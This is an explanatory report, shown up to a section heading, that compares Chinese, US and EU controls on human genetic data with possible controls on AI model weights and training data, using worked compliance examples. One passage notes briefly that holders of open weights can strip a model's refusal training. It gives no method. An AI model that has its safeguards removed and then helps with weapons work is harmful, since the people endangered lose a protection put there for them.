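# National controls on human genetic data as precedents for controlling AI models and data

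## Why compare controls on genetic data with controls on AI?

Human genetic data is information read from people's DNA, and several governments restrict its movement across their borders. China has required official approval for sending it abroad since 1998. Since 2025, the United States has forbidden most commercial deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to it in bulk. The European Union lets health data leave under conditions set mainly by its general privacy law.

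Governments now face a similar question about the data that AI models learn from and the long lists of numbers that the learning produces. The US government put export controls on some of those numbers in January 2025 and withdrew them in November 2026. The rules on genetic data have been in use for longer, so they are an obvious place to look for lessons. Those lessons may not carry over, because genetic data resembles AI models and their training data in some ways and is very different in others.

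### What the files are

A genome is a person's complete set of genetic information. A sequencing machine reads a sample in short fragments, and software then lists the variants, which are the places where the person's genome differs from a standard reference. UK Biobank, a British research charity, holds samples and health records from about 500,000 volunteers. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.5 billion variants across the group. Researchers match these variants to illnesses in the health records, which helps them choose targets for new drugs.

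The sequencing machines read each position about 32 times on average, so the data is bulky. *Optimizing UK biobank cloud-based research analysis platform to fine-map coronary artery disease* (Sng, Kaphle and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole collection at 27,500 terabytes, or about 56 gigabytes a person. Files that list only the variants total 1,510 terabytes, or about 3 gigabytes a person.

A language model's training dataset is mostly text and computer code. Developers measure it in tokens, which are fragments of text a few letters long. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the model of the same name, gives a dataset size of about 12.5 trillion tokens, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10.5 trillion. At four bytes a token, a rough rule for English, these datasets would take up about 40 to 50 terabytes each.

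Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on the data. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes the weights as essentially the model's "knowledge". Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (The Standard, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model in the world, meaning the largest whose weights anyone may download. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so they fit on a pocket-sized portable drive.

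### Copying and recall

All of these files cost a great deal to make and very little to copy. Over a one-gigabit office connection, copying Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours, and copying 50 terabytes of training text takes under five days. The full UK Biobank collection would take about seven years, so size gives the biggest genome collections some protection. That protection is limited because few buyers need the raw readings. Variant files for 100 people would take about 40 minutes to copy, and the US rule classes genomes from more than 100 people as bulk data.

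Copying data also leaves the original in place, so the holder may never notice the loss, and a court order to delete the data is useless against copies that nobody knows about. People whose genetic data is copied can't get new DNA the way they can get a new credit card, as the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *China’s Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (2021) pointed out. The loss also exposes their relatives, and possibly their descendants, as the US counterintelligence notice *Safeguarding Our Future* (2022) noted.

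*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, likewise says that published weights have "no undo button". Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the running model, so the danger they face is theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that sellers were offering its participants' health data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The British minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data* that at least one of three listings appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data contained no names or addresses, and the authorities believe that nobody bought it.

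UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) traced the listings to Chinese hospitals with approved research projects, and no hacking was involved. In two of the cases, the lead researchers said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account to export tables of data, but the committee had little opportunity to check this independently. Older copies are arguably a harder problem, because from 2012 until mid-2024 approved researchers could download much of the data to their own computers if they signed a promise to delete it afterwards. The committee now wants those copies removed "as far as possible", and it probably can't ask for much more. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen access in phases, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions.

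### Why states control genetic data

Governments give five main reasons, and they mix them freely.

One reason is privacy. In *Statement for the Record*, a submission to a US congressional commission, Moreau (2026) argued that the right to privacy rests on personal autonomy and needs no proof of actual harm. On this view, a leak wrongs people even if no one misuses the data.

Counterintelligence officials worry that a foreign state could combine genetic and health data with stolen financial or personnel records, find an official with an addiction or a hidden illness, and pressure that person. An expert told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, that a foreign service might also identify undercover officers from DNA left behind on an operation. Removing names from the data gives only limited protection. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) cites a 2018 projection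 that 60 percent of searches in large public genome repositories could turn up a third cousin or closer relative. Age and sex may then be enough to narrow the search to one person.

Biological security is the most dramatic reason but has the weakest support. Three of the five experts GAO interviewed said that hostile countries could use genomic data to design pathogens that target particular ethnic groups. One of those three called the idea futuristic, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, noted that scientists still dispute it. GAO also lists the broader concern that such data could help in developing new biological weapons of any kind.

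Genetic data also has commercial value. Large and varied genome collections help companies develop drugs, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center complained that China gathers American data while severely restricting access to its own. Chinese officials make a similar argument in reverse. Chen and Song (2018) report in *China*, a review of Chinese genomic data law, that the science ministry regards the country's genetic material as a strategic resource in international competition.

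The last reason is sovereignty, the idea that a population's genetic inheritance belongs in some sense to the nation. Chen and Song trace China's first national rules to a 1997 scandal, when the media reported that two epidemiologists affiliated with Harvard had collected blood from more than 16,000 villagers in Anhui province without proper consent. Prominent Chinese scientists called for protection against foreign exploitation, and the government responded quickly. Song, Liu and Meng (2025) still see an emphasis on national sovereignty as the distinctive feature of the Chinese system. Article 1 of the State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024) gives the aims as public health, national security and the public interest, and does not mention privacy.

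Genetics also has a long tradition of open data sharing. The Human Genome Project, which finished the first human sequence in 2003, put all its data in public databases with no limits on use. NIH officials told GAO that sharing data with foreign researchers still strengthens the US economy.

### Which reasons reappear for AI

Of the reasons for controlling genetic data, protecting commercial advantage applies most directly to AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole the weights of a leading model could wipe out years of technological advantage. The thief could skip the research behind a model that would have cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. SIPRI lists protecting the competitiveness of national AI industries among governments' motives for controls, along with reducing security risks and keeping a military lead.

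People also fear that AI, like genetic data, could help someone develop weapons. A genome dataset would at most be an input to weapons research, while a capable model might do part of the research. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards. SIPRI notes that export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad, already cover AI models and training data destined for biological weapons.

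Privacy and counterintelligence concerns apply mainly to training data, which may contain personal records. They apply to a model's weights only if the model has retained such records in a form that can be extracted. Sovereignty in the Chinese sense has no close counterpart for weights, because a company makes them and no population inherits them.

Concerns about AI are also part of the case for the genetic rules. The US Justice Department said in its fact sheet on the 2025 rule that hostile countries use AI to exploit Americans' personal data more effectively. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center had warned in 2021 that US health data was helping to fuel China's AI industry. Some genetic data is already used to train AI, so the controls on it are partly controls on AI.

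Genetic data and AI models differ in obvious ways. A genome describes a person and stays accurate for life, while a model's weights are a manufactured tool that newer models soon surpass. Anyone with a sequencing machine and willing volunteers can collect new genomes, but few companies can train a leading model. Part of a genome dataset is still useful, but part of a weights file is much less so. Some developers also deliberately release their weights, and no state controlling genetic data has had to deal with voluntary release on the same scale.

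### The legal tools

The regimes in this comparison use five tools, often in combination.

China requires a licence for each project, so genetic data cannot be shared until an official has approved the particular collaboration. The National Health Commission requires, among other conditions, that joint research pose no threat to public health, national security or the public interest, and that both a Chinese and a foreign institution take part. This system lets the authority see every lawful project in advance, but it also has to read every application.

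The US rule restricts access to bulk genetic data according to who receives it. It names six "countries of concern", defines the companies and people tied to them, and forbids Americans to give any of these access in a commercial deal unless an exemption or licence applies. Deals with everyone else stay lawful, but Americans who sell the data to other foreign buyers must have them promise by contract not to pass it on, because a middleman could otherwise be used to get around the ban.

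That promise is an example of a third tool, conditions on transfer, which lets data be sent with duties attached. European law relies heavily on this approach. Data may flow freely to countries whose protection the EU has judged adequate, and elsewhere usually under contractual safeguards. The United States also allows some deals that would expose other sensitive data to the six countries, such as hiring a vendor or an employee, if the American side puts specified security measures in place.

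Data localisation rules require data to be stored locally. They regulate where data is kept rather than transactions involving it. Chen and Song describe a Chinese health ministry measure that prohibited hospitals and other health institutions from keeping patient information on servers abroad. The measure also ruled out the foreign cloud systems that many international research groups depend on.

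The fifth tool is access without transfer. The data stays on a controlled system, where approved researchers log in, run their analysis and take away only the results. UK Biobank built such a platform in 2020, and the EU is adopting the principle for the reuse of health records. The system is weakest at the point where results leave it. UK Biobank used policy and technical controls to restrict downloads of participants' data, but no one checked what researchers took out as "results", which made the 2026 exports possible. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concluded from the case that oversight has to continue after a researcher gains access. A company that sells the use of a closed AI model over the internet has a similar arrangement. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, though the answers can help a competitor train a similar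 model.

### Three tests

To compare rules this different, the sections that follow put the same three questions to each.

A control is feasible if its rule can define what it covers and the holder can keep hold of the controlled item. Counting people's genomes is fairly easy, but it is hard to decide whether a general-purpose model counts as software "specially designed" for a controlled weapon. SIPRI finds that national authorities interpret that phrase differently.

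Enforcement depends on finding breaches and punishing them, so a low number of known cases can mislead. GAO reported that NIH discovered violations of its genomic data rules between 2018 and 2024 by reviewing researchers' progress updates or hearing from the researchers themselves or from whistleblowers. NIH did not proactively audit specific security requirements such as encryption, so it had no good way of knowing what it had missed. Transfers of AI files are also hard to detect because they cross borders electronically and customs officers never see them. SIPRI expects that proving a violation will take specialised audits and digital forensics.

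The third test is what side effects the rule has on research, trade and the behaviour of other states. NIH officials told GAO that limits on foreign researchers also bring extra restrictions for American ones, which can slow discoveries and give other countries a chance to take the lead. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable AI models and training data would seriously disrupt development and commerce.

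The answers depend on which of the five reasons a rule is meant to serve. The US rule, for instance, barely restricts purely domestic deals between Americans, which would be a large gap in a privacy law but is not a flaw in a counterintelligence measure.

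## How does China control human genetic samples and data?

Chinese law calls both samples and data human genetic resources (HGR). The term covers blood, tissue, cells and other material containing human genes, as well as the genetic information derived from it. Foreign companies and universities may work with HGR only alongside a Chinese partner and, for most research, with a licence. Taking the data out of the country requires further steps, including some under China's privacy and data security laws.

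### From the 1998 measures to the present rules

The science and health ministries issued the first national rules, the Interim Measures, in 1998, after the blood-collection scandal in Anhui. *《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）》亮点快评* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the measures as dormant until 2015, when the science ministry published a guide to applying for permits.

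In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. In *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, Nye and Sun argue that the scandal made China's leaders more determined to centralise control. The State Council replaced the Interim Measures with a full Regulation in 2019. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, then put state sovereignty over genetic resources into statute. It also requires anyone giving Chinese genetic information to foreigners to report the transfer beforehand and submit a backup of the information. Because this duty is in a statute, an agency can't abolish it by rewriting its own rules.

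The science ministry's *Implementing Rules* (2023), which took effect on 1 July 2023, contain most of the working detail. A government reorganisation announced that March moved the centre that handles applications to the National Health Commission, and the State Council amended the Regulation a year later to put the commission in charge from 1 May 2024. The Rules still name the science ministry throughout, although the commission now does the work. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because the science and health authorities had shared responsibility on paper since 1998, with the office housed in the science ministry (Gu, You and colleagues, 2024, *《人类遗传资源管理条例》再次修订*).

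*Biotechnology Faces Boom Period, China's Genetic Resource Regulation Seeks Change* (Jiang and Cui, 2024) reported that the change of ministry was the first sign of a coming relaxation. But some relaxation had already happened, so the change of ministry can't explain the whole trend. In 2019 a large population study needed a collection permit if it involved 500 people, and the 2023 Rules raised the figure to more than 3,000. In its explanation of those Rules, the science ministry promised firm control where it was needed and real freedom elsewhere.

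### Foreign parties and their Chinese partners

The Regulation bars foreign organisations and individuals from collecting or storing genetic resources in China or sending them abroad. The ban also covers institutions in China that foreigners set up or actually control, and violators can face heavy fines. A foreign party that wants to use Chinese genetic resources in research has to work with a Chinese research institute, university, hospital or company.

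Under the 2023 Rules, a company in China counts as foreign if foreigners hold at least 50 percent of its shares, voting rights or similar interests. It also counts as foreign if they hold less but can dominate or heavily influence its decisions through votes, investments or contracts. The inclusion of contracts matters to many Chinese technology and biotech firms, which raise money abroad through a "variable interest entity". In this arrangement, an offshore company controls the Chinese business by contract and owns little or none of it. Ropes & Gray (2023), a US law firm, concluded that such a business could be a foreign party even if Chinese people founded and run it. Companies in Hong Kong and Macau under mainland Chinese control count as Chinese.

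The test is unclear in some cases. Gu, You and colleagues give the example of a firm with a foreign chief executive whose foreign investors hold less than half the shares and less than half the board seats. In 2024, companies were still unsure whether this counted as control.

The 2019 Regulation requires the Chinese partner to take a real part in the research from start to finish. The foreign side must give its partner full access to the records and data, along with a backup copy. Both sides must apply for and own any resulting patents together, but they can divide other results by contract. These duties address the complaint about foreign exploitation that led to the 1998 rules.

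Joint patents are often the hardest part of a cross-border licensing deal, according to *Strategic Compliance* (2026), a guide from Morgan Lewis, another US law firm. The guide recommends that the Chinese partner give the foreign company an exclusive, worldwide and irrevocable licence to its share of the patent. The foreign company can then control the patent's commercial use even though the partners own it jointly. There is no similar way around the access duty, but the 2023 Rules limited it to records and data produced with Chinese genetic resources.

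### Licences, filings and reports

Besides licences, the system uses filings and prior reports. A filing records the details of a clinical trial before it starts. A prior report covers genetic information that a Chinese holder wants to share with a foreign party.

| Activity | Procedure | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting genetic resources | Licence | Applies to certain families and regions, and to population studies of more than 3,000 people |
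| Keeping a collection for research | Licence | Covers collection too; the holder reports every year |
| International research | Licence | The Chinese and foreign partners apply together |
| Trial to get a drug or device approved in China | Filing | Samples stay in China, and testing takes place at the hospital or a domestic laboratory named in the trial plan |
| Sending samples abroad | Licence and export certificate | The partners can include this in their research application |
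| Giving genetic information to a foreign party | Prior report and backup | Approved partners may be exempt; some data needs a security review |

The protected families are those in which a hereditary disease or unusual trait runs through at least three generations. Common conditions such as diabetes don't count. The protected regions are isolated or extreme places whose long-term residents have developed distinctive physical traits. The system doesn't cover ordinary medical care, blood donation or criminal investigations.

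An application for international research must include a plan for sharing the benefits, and the project must pass ethics review in both countries. If the foreign partner can't supply its own review, it may accept the Chinese one. The authority has 20 working days to decide, or 30 with a senior official's approval, but the wait can be longer because time spent on expert review doesn't count towards the limit. Within six months of the licence's expiry, the partners must report jointly on how they used the samples and data.

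Drug companies usually prefer the filing route, but it doesn't cover everything in a trial. Many trials collect extra samples to study questions such as which genes predict a good response to a drug. The 2023 Rules treat this as exploratory research, which requires a licence even when the main trial needs only a filing.

The prior report works more like a permission than a formality. Under the National Health Commission's *Scope and procedures for prior reporting of China's human genetic resources information*, the Chinese holder describes the purpose, the recipient and the risks, uploads a backup to a state platform, and may share the data only after the commission has issued a registration number. *China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual wait at one to two weeks.

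This backup goes to the state and is separate from the copy that the Chinese partner receives. Partners in a licensed or filed project can skip the report and the backup if their contract lets them both use the data. The exemption covers only transfers between the partners, not later transfers to anyone else.

### The 500-person security review

In addition to the report, the Regulation requires a security review whenever sharing genetic information with foreigners might affect public health, national security or the public interest. That wording gave companies very little guidance, so the 2023 Rules list specific cases. These include data on the protected families and regions, and sequences of the genome or exome (the small part of the genome that codes for proteins) from more than 500 people. The list also covers anything else that might affect those interests.

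The numerical threshold is easy to apply but measures risk only crudely. Genomes from 501 patients with a common illness need a review, while genomes from 499 may not, however detailed the attached health records are. The open-ended final category lets officials review a smaller but more worrying dataset, but it makes the rules less predictable than a fixed number alone would.

Experts assess the case and the authority makes the decision. It can approve the transfer, ask for more material before approving it, or refuse. The Rules set no deadline for the review, and in 2024 Gu, You and colleagues listed the review's criteria among the points that companies wanted officials to clarify. The Rules exempt partners in a licensed project from the separate report and backup, but the article on security reviews has no such exemption.

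### How the other data laws add to this

The health commission's approval covers only genetic resources. Two general laws from 2021 also apply, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs their export procedures. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control*, a US think tank report on Chinese health data, notes that approval under one system does not guarantee approval under the other.

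The Personal Information Protection Law treats medical and genetic data as sensitive. The law still applies when codes replace patients' names, because the hospital keeps the list that links codes to people. The exporter must assess the risks, tell each patient who will receive the data and why, and then get consent to the transfer that is separate from consent to join the study. In a 2024 case that did not involve health data, a Chinese court rejected consent that a company had buried in a long privacy policy.

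The export procedure depends mainly on how many people's data an organisation sends abroad. An organisation that has exported sensitive data on at least 10,000 people since 1 January of the current year needs a security assessment from the internet regulator, which can take months. Below that threshold, it can usually sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate from an approved body instead. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" need the assessment however few people's data they export, and some large public hospitals may count as such operators.

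The Data Security Law adds a category of "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. Exporting this data also requires the regulator's assessment. Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much genetic data counts as important. Nye and Sun believe that genomic data on Chinese populations is potentially important by default. Morgan Lewis relies on a 2024 rule that exporters need not declare data as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a designation. Morgan Lewis describes the export procedure better, but the Atlantic Council argues that the law is deliberately vague so that regulators can decide case by case. A company with a large genome collection would be unwise to assume its data is not important just because the authorities have not said that it is.

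### A study of 600 patients

Suppose a foreign drug company and a Shanghai hospital want to sequence the genomes of 600 patients with a common cancer. They hope to find new drug targets and want to publish the results with the genomes.

The company is a foreign party, so the hospital has to collect the samples. A subsidiary in Shanghai wouldn't help, because it would also count as foreign if it were under foreign control. The hospital doesn't need a collection licence, because 600 patients is well below the threshold of 3,000 and the patients don't come from a protected family or region. It does need ethics approval and each patient's written consent.

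The partners then apply together for an international research licence. If they were running a trial to get a drug approved in China, a filing could cover the trial itself, but the search for new drug targets would probably count as exploratory research and still need the licence. They decide to sequence the samples in Shanghai. Sending the samples to a laboratory abroad would require an export plan in the application and a certificate for customs.

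Once the work starts, the hospital's researchers take part throughout and receive all the records and data, with a backup. The company wants its own copy at headquarters. The contract provides for joint use, so the hospital needn't file a separate report first. But the data covers more than 500 people, so it must pass a security review before the company can have it.

The hospital must also comply with the privacy law. Six hundred patients are far below the 10,000 limit, so it should need only a risk assessment, separate consent, and either a standard contract or a certificate. That changes if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the authorities have designated the data as important, or the hospital has already exported thousands of other patients' records that year.

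The hospital must repeat much of this process to publish the genomes. Putting them in an international database gives foreigners outside the project access to them, so the joint-use exemption no longer applies. The hospital must report the plan, upload a backup to the state platform and wait for a registration number. The dataset is also large enough to require the security review.

Privacy law makes a fully open database harder still, because the hospital is supposed to tell patients who will receive their data abroad, and it can't name everyone who might download a public file. A database with a committee that vets each applicant would fit better, and the commission's procedure has a place for the committee's rules, but a new recipient may require another report. The partners could instead publish only group results, such as how often a gene variant appears among the patients, but the 2023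 Rules don't settle whether those results count as genetic information.

### What the May 2026 draft would change

On 8 May 2026 the National Health Commission published draft Implementing Rules to replace those of 2023, and it took comments until 7 June. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 Rules presumably still apply.

The draft would raise the threshold for a collection licence from 3,000 people to 10,000 and forbid researchers from splitting a study to stay below it. Data and samples from protected families and regions would need a collection licence only if they appeared on an official published list. Ownership alone would determine whether a firm is foreign, with the threshold at 50 percent. Many firms that foreigners control by contract could then count as Chinese, although Gu, Zheng and colleagues caution that the final rules or later practice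 might take such contracts into account again.

The commission would also confirm clinical trial filings faster. If no genetic information leaves China, it would normally confirm a filing on the day it arrives, or on the next working day if it arrives after hours. The draft does not define what counts as leaving China. A foreign sponsor that reads trial data on a Chinese server from Boston might count as exporting it, in which case far fewer trials would qualify for the faster confirmation.

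The draft's definition of genetic information is likely to change little in practice. Morgan Lewis also expects relief from a narrower definition, because the draft leaves out purely clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data, but the 2023 Rules already exclude all four. If anything, the draft's wording is broader. It expressly adds data on gene activity and on chemical marks that affect it, as well as linked information about disease, but the commission's reporting procedure already covers this material.

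The draft drops the list of cases that need a security review, including the one for data on more than 500 people. It contains no clause keeping closer oversight above that number, although the Atlantic Council reports that it does. The commission can't remove the general duty to undergo review in the State Council's Regulation, so officials could still demand a review of a dataset that worried them, but companies would find it harder to predict when.

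The draft offers a shorter form of prior report for papers and conferences. Researchers would have to submit their data to the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state data centre in Beijing, before the paper appears or the conference begins. The submission would count as the report, so researchers would not have to wait for a registration number. Information that is already public would need no report.

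For the 600-patient study, the licence, the hospital's rights and the privacy law's requirements would stay the same. To keep their exemption from reporting, the partners would have to name the company as a recipient in their application. The security review would no longer be automatic, and the hospital would send the genomes to the Beijing centre and then publish.

### Deregulation or wider state access?

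Lawyers who advise drug companies read the draft as deregulation. Gu, Zheng and colleagues see a move from strict control to "precision governance", and Morgan Lewis calls the draft major relief. Nye and Sun instead see an attempt to widen the state's access to genetic data, because researchers would have to deposit data in a state repository before disclosing it abroad. They also point out that the exemption for research partners would narrow to cover only recipients named in advance.

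The deposit is less new than Nye and Sun suggest. Researchers must already give the state a backup before they publish genetic information abroad, and the upload platform is on the Beijing centre's website. The centre's main sequence archive had already grown from about 15 petabytes in mid-2022 to more than 100 in February 2026, before the draft came out. The archive also holds non-human data, so its size doesn't measure how much Chinese genetic information the state holds. The 2019 Regulation already lets the state use material from licensed collections for public health, national security or the public interest.

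The deregulation reading therefore fits more of the text, but the two readings are compatible, because the state would give up a routine chance to stop a publication and still receive the data. A drug company would care most about the shorter wait. Neither the draft nor the rules it would replace would reassure anyone worried about what the Chinese state could do with a national collection of genomes.

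Some of the checking may move to ethics committees. On 25 May 2026 the science ministry, which no longer runs the licensing system, issued ethical guidelines for research on human genetic data. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research* (2026) says they cover data from human samples that directly reflects genetic information. The guidelines are meant to protect related groups as well as participants, according to Xu, Liu and Li's *Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Human Genetic Data Research* (2026).

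MLex's *China tightens oversight of human genetic data with new ethics guidelines* (2026) describes the guidelines as tighter oversight, while the Atlantic Council connects them with the looser draft. According to the Council, committees at hospitals and universities would take over part of the work of central security reviews for lower-risk research, checking consent, privacy and data-sharing plans. The Shanghai hospital's committee must already approve the 600-patient study before the partners can get a licence. It should be able to judge whether the patients understood what they agreed to, but it is much less clear that it could judge a risk to national security.

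## How does the United States keep bulk genetic data from rival states?

A federal rule lists the kinds of deals that Americans may not make with six countries. Companies and universities have to work out for themselves whether a contract is prohibited, mostly by checking who would get the data, how many Americans it covers and whether anyone is paying for it. US officials are not involved in most of these decisions, whereas Chinese officials approve research projects one at a time.

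### A rule built on emergency powers

The rule is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use IEEPA to restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. On 28 February 2024 President Biden used it to issue Executive Order 14117, which directed the Attorney General to write rules limiting rival states' access to Americans' data. The order widened an emergency that President Trump had declared in 2019 over foreign technology in US communications networks.

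After two rounds of public comment, the Department of Justice (2025) published the final rule on 8 January 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The bans took effect on 8 April, after Trump had returned to office. For the first three months, the department gave low priority to civil cases against anyone trying in good faith to comply. Duties to audit deals and report rejected offers took effect on 6 October. The department calls the scheme the Data Security Program (DSP).

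A government committee could already review foreign investments in US companies that held sensitive data, but it had no power over ordinary sales of that data. The rule was meant to fill this gap. The department cited a case in which journalists obtained 3.6 billion phone locations from a data broker and used them to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials. That case involved no genetic data, but federal law also did not flatly bar a genetic testing company from selling its database to a Chinese buyer.

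Congress closed part of the gap in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA). The act forbids data brokers to supply Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities they control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it case by case. *Data Security Program* (2025), the Department of Justice's official answers to common questions about its program of that name (DSP), lists the differences between the program and PADFAA. PADFAA covers some data the DSP leaves out, such as private messages and photographs. But it applies only to brokers who trade in data that others collected, so it doesn't cover a testing company selling its own customers' results. It also allows transfers that the individual requests, and it doesn't expressly address resale through a middleman.

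### Who is a covered person?

The DSP names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela as countries of concern. It restricts deals with their governments and with "covered persons", who are:

- foreign companies with their headquarters or legal registration in one of the six countries
- foreign companies in which those countries or other covered persons together hold at least 50 percent, directly or through other firms
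- foreigners who work for one of the six governments or for a covered company
- foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries
- anyone else whom the Attorney General designates, for instance because a country of concern controls them.

Shareholdings are added together, so a company counts as a covered person if two covered persons each own 25 percent of it. Control without ownership is not enough unless the Attorney General designates the company. China's draft rules of May 2026 would move to a similar test.

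Where people live matters more than their nationality. A Chinese citizen in Boston counts as a US person, like anyone else in the country, and may normally work with the data. A Chinese citizen living in Germany isn't covered either, unless their employer is. The Department of Justice's web page *Data Security* describes the DSP as "what are effectively export controls". Unlike the DSP, though, ordinary export controls can treat showing restricted technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

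A subsidiary organized only under US law is a US person, even if a Chinese company owns all of it. It can hold Americans' genomic data without becoming a covered person, unless the Attorney General designates it as one. But the parent and its staff in China are covered persons, so the subsidiary can't sell them the data or hire them to manage it.

### How much data counts as bulk?

The main restrictions apply only to data on more than a set number of Americans, or of devices linked to them. Selling or licensing data above these limits to a covered person is always banned. The last column of the table gives the rules for covered persons who would get access as suppliers, employees or investors.

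| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than | Supply, employment and investment deals |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic data, including genetic test results | 100 people | Banned |
| Epigenomic data (chemical changes that affect gene activity) | 1,000 people | Banned |
| Proteomic data (proteins) | 1,000 people | Banned |
| Transcriptomic data (RNA, the working copies of genes) | 1,000 people | Banned |
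| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
| Precise location data | 1,000 devices | Allowed with security measures |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people | Allowed with security measures |
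| A mixture of these | The lowest limit for any kind included | Banned if it includes bulk data from the first four rows |

The first four rows together are "human 'omic data" under the rule. This category excludes routine clinical measurements of a patient's proteins or RNA, because they don't cover the whole system, but there is no such exception for genetic tests.

The limits apply to each pair of parties over a rolling 12-month period. Suppose an American company sells 60 people's genomes to a Chinese drug firm in March and plans to sell it 60 other people's in September. The second sale would be illegal because it would bring the total to 120 people. It would be lawful if the company waited until the following April, or if the second batch covered the same 60 people. Sales to two unrelated buyers count separately, but splitting a deal to stay under the limit breaks a separate ban on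 evasion.

Combining different types of data can lower the limit. A file of 5,000 people's health records is too small to be bulk health data, but if it also contains genetic data, the limit for the whole file drops to 100 people.

The Justice Department says it based the limits on the threats, vulnerabilities and consequences associated with each kind of data. The limits are still crude, like China's 500-person threshold, because a single genome could be enough to blackmail an official. The DSP partly addresses this by covering any amount of data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers. But an unlabelled file of 80 genomes could include several soldiers and still fall below the limit, because the rule depends on how the seller markets the data.

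### What the security measures allow

The outright ban on sales covers every kind of data in the table. The rule calls these deals "data brokerage", which it defines broadly as selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial transfer. A database that charges a membership fee can qualify, and so can a chatbot that reveals the health records used to train it.

Supply, employment and investment deals fall into a second tier of "restricted" transactions, unless they involve bulk 'omic data. Restricted deals may go ahead if the American side follows security requirements from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule does not cover small passive investments.

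A US hospital might hire a company in Shenzhen to run the computer system that holds 12,000 patients' health records. Because the company is a covered person and 12,000 is above the limit of 10,000, the hospital would have to apply the CISA requirements. These include access controls, and the hospital must also either hide the data with some combination of masking, encryption and other techniques or deny access completely. If the records were encrypted, the company's engineers could maintain the servers without having the key.

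The hospital couldn't sign the contract if the engineers had to read identifiable records to do their job. The department expects such cases to be relatively rare. The hospital can't replace the official requirements with its own safeguards, even if it believes they work as well. If it had only 9,000 records and no other bulk data, it could sign the same contract without any of these measures.

The hospital should also check how many of the records include genetic test results. If more than 100 do, the file contains bulk genomic data and the contract is banned.

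### Why genetic data gets no second tier

For bulk 'omic data, the DSP bans supply, employment and investment deals as well as sales. The ban extends to blood, tissue and other human samples that could yield such data in bulk. Parts of the department's guidance mention only genomic data when describing this ban, but the rule covers all four kinds of 'omic data.

Suppose an American biotech firm wants a contractor in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company to analyse 150 patients' genomes. The firm can't sign the contract, whatever security it offers, because the contractor is a covered person and 150 genomes is over the limit of 100. Sending 150 blood samples instead would also be illegal, unless the contractor wanted them solely to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. If the contractor were registered only in Delaware, it would be a US person despite its Chinese owner, and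 the firm could hire it as long as the arrangement wasn't a way of passing the genomes to China.

Removing names from data or encrypting it does not change whether it counts as bulk. According to the department's guidance, hostile states can still identify people from anonymised data if they have enough of it. Masking and encryption help a company meet the CISA requirements for health or financial data, but not for genomes. In one of the rule's examples, a US cloud company that stores a genomics clinic's data is banned from employing technicians in a country of concern, even though they can access the data only in encrypted form.

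This is partly because a person's genetic data doesn't change, so a thief can keep an encrypted file until someone finds a way to break the encryption, and the data will still be useful. Masking is also less reliable for genetic data, because relatives' DNA can identify a person.

Another reason is that Chinese companies often obtain the data by working as suppliers, which a ban on data sales alone would not cover. In its case for the rule, the Justice Department cited a 2024 report to Congress, which warned that Chinese genomics firms' large role in US research and health care gave them access to American data. Encryption would rarely solve the problem either, because a contractor usually can't analyse a genome it can't read.

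That argument works well for sequencing and analysis but less well for investment. A Chinese fund that takes a board seat at an American genomics company appears to fall under the ban even if its contract denies it the data. The DSP's test for access applies before any safeguards are considered, and it treats an investor with real influence as able to get the data. The company loses the investment even when good safeguards would have protected the genomes.

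### Research and medicine

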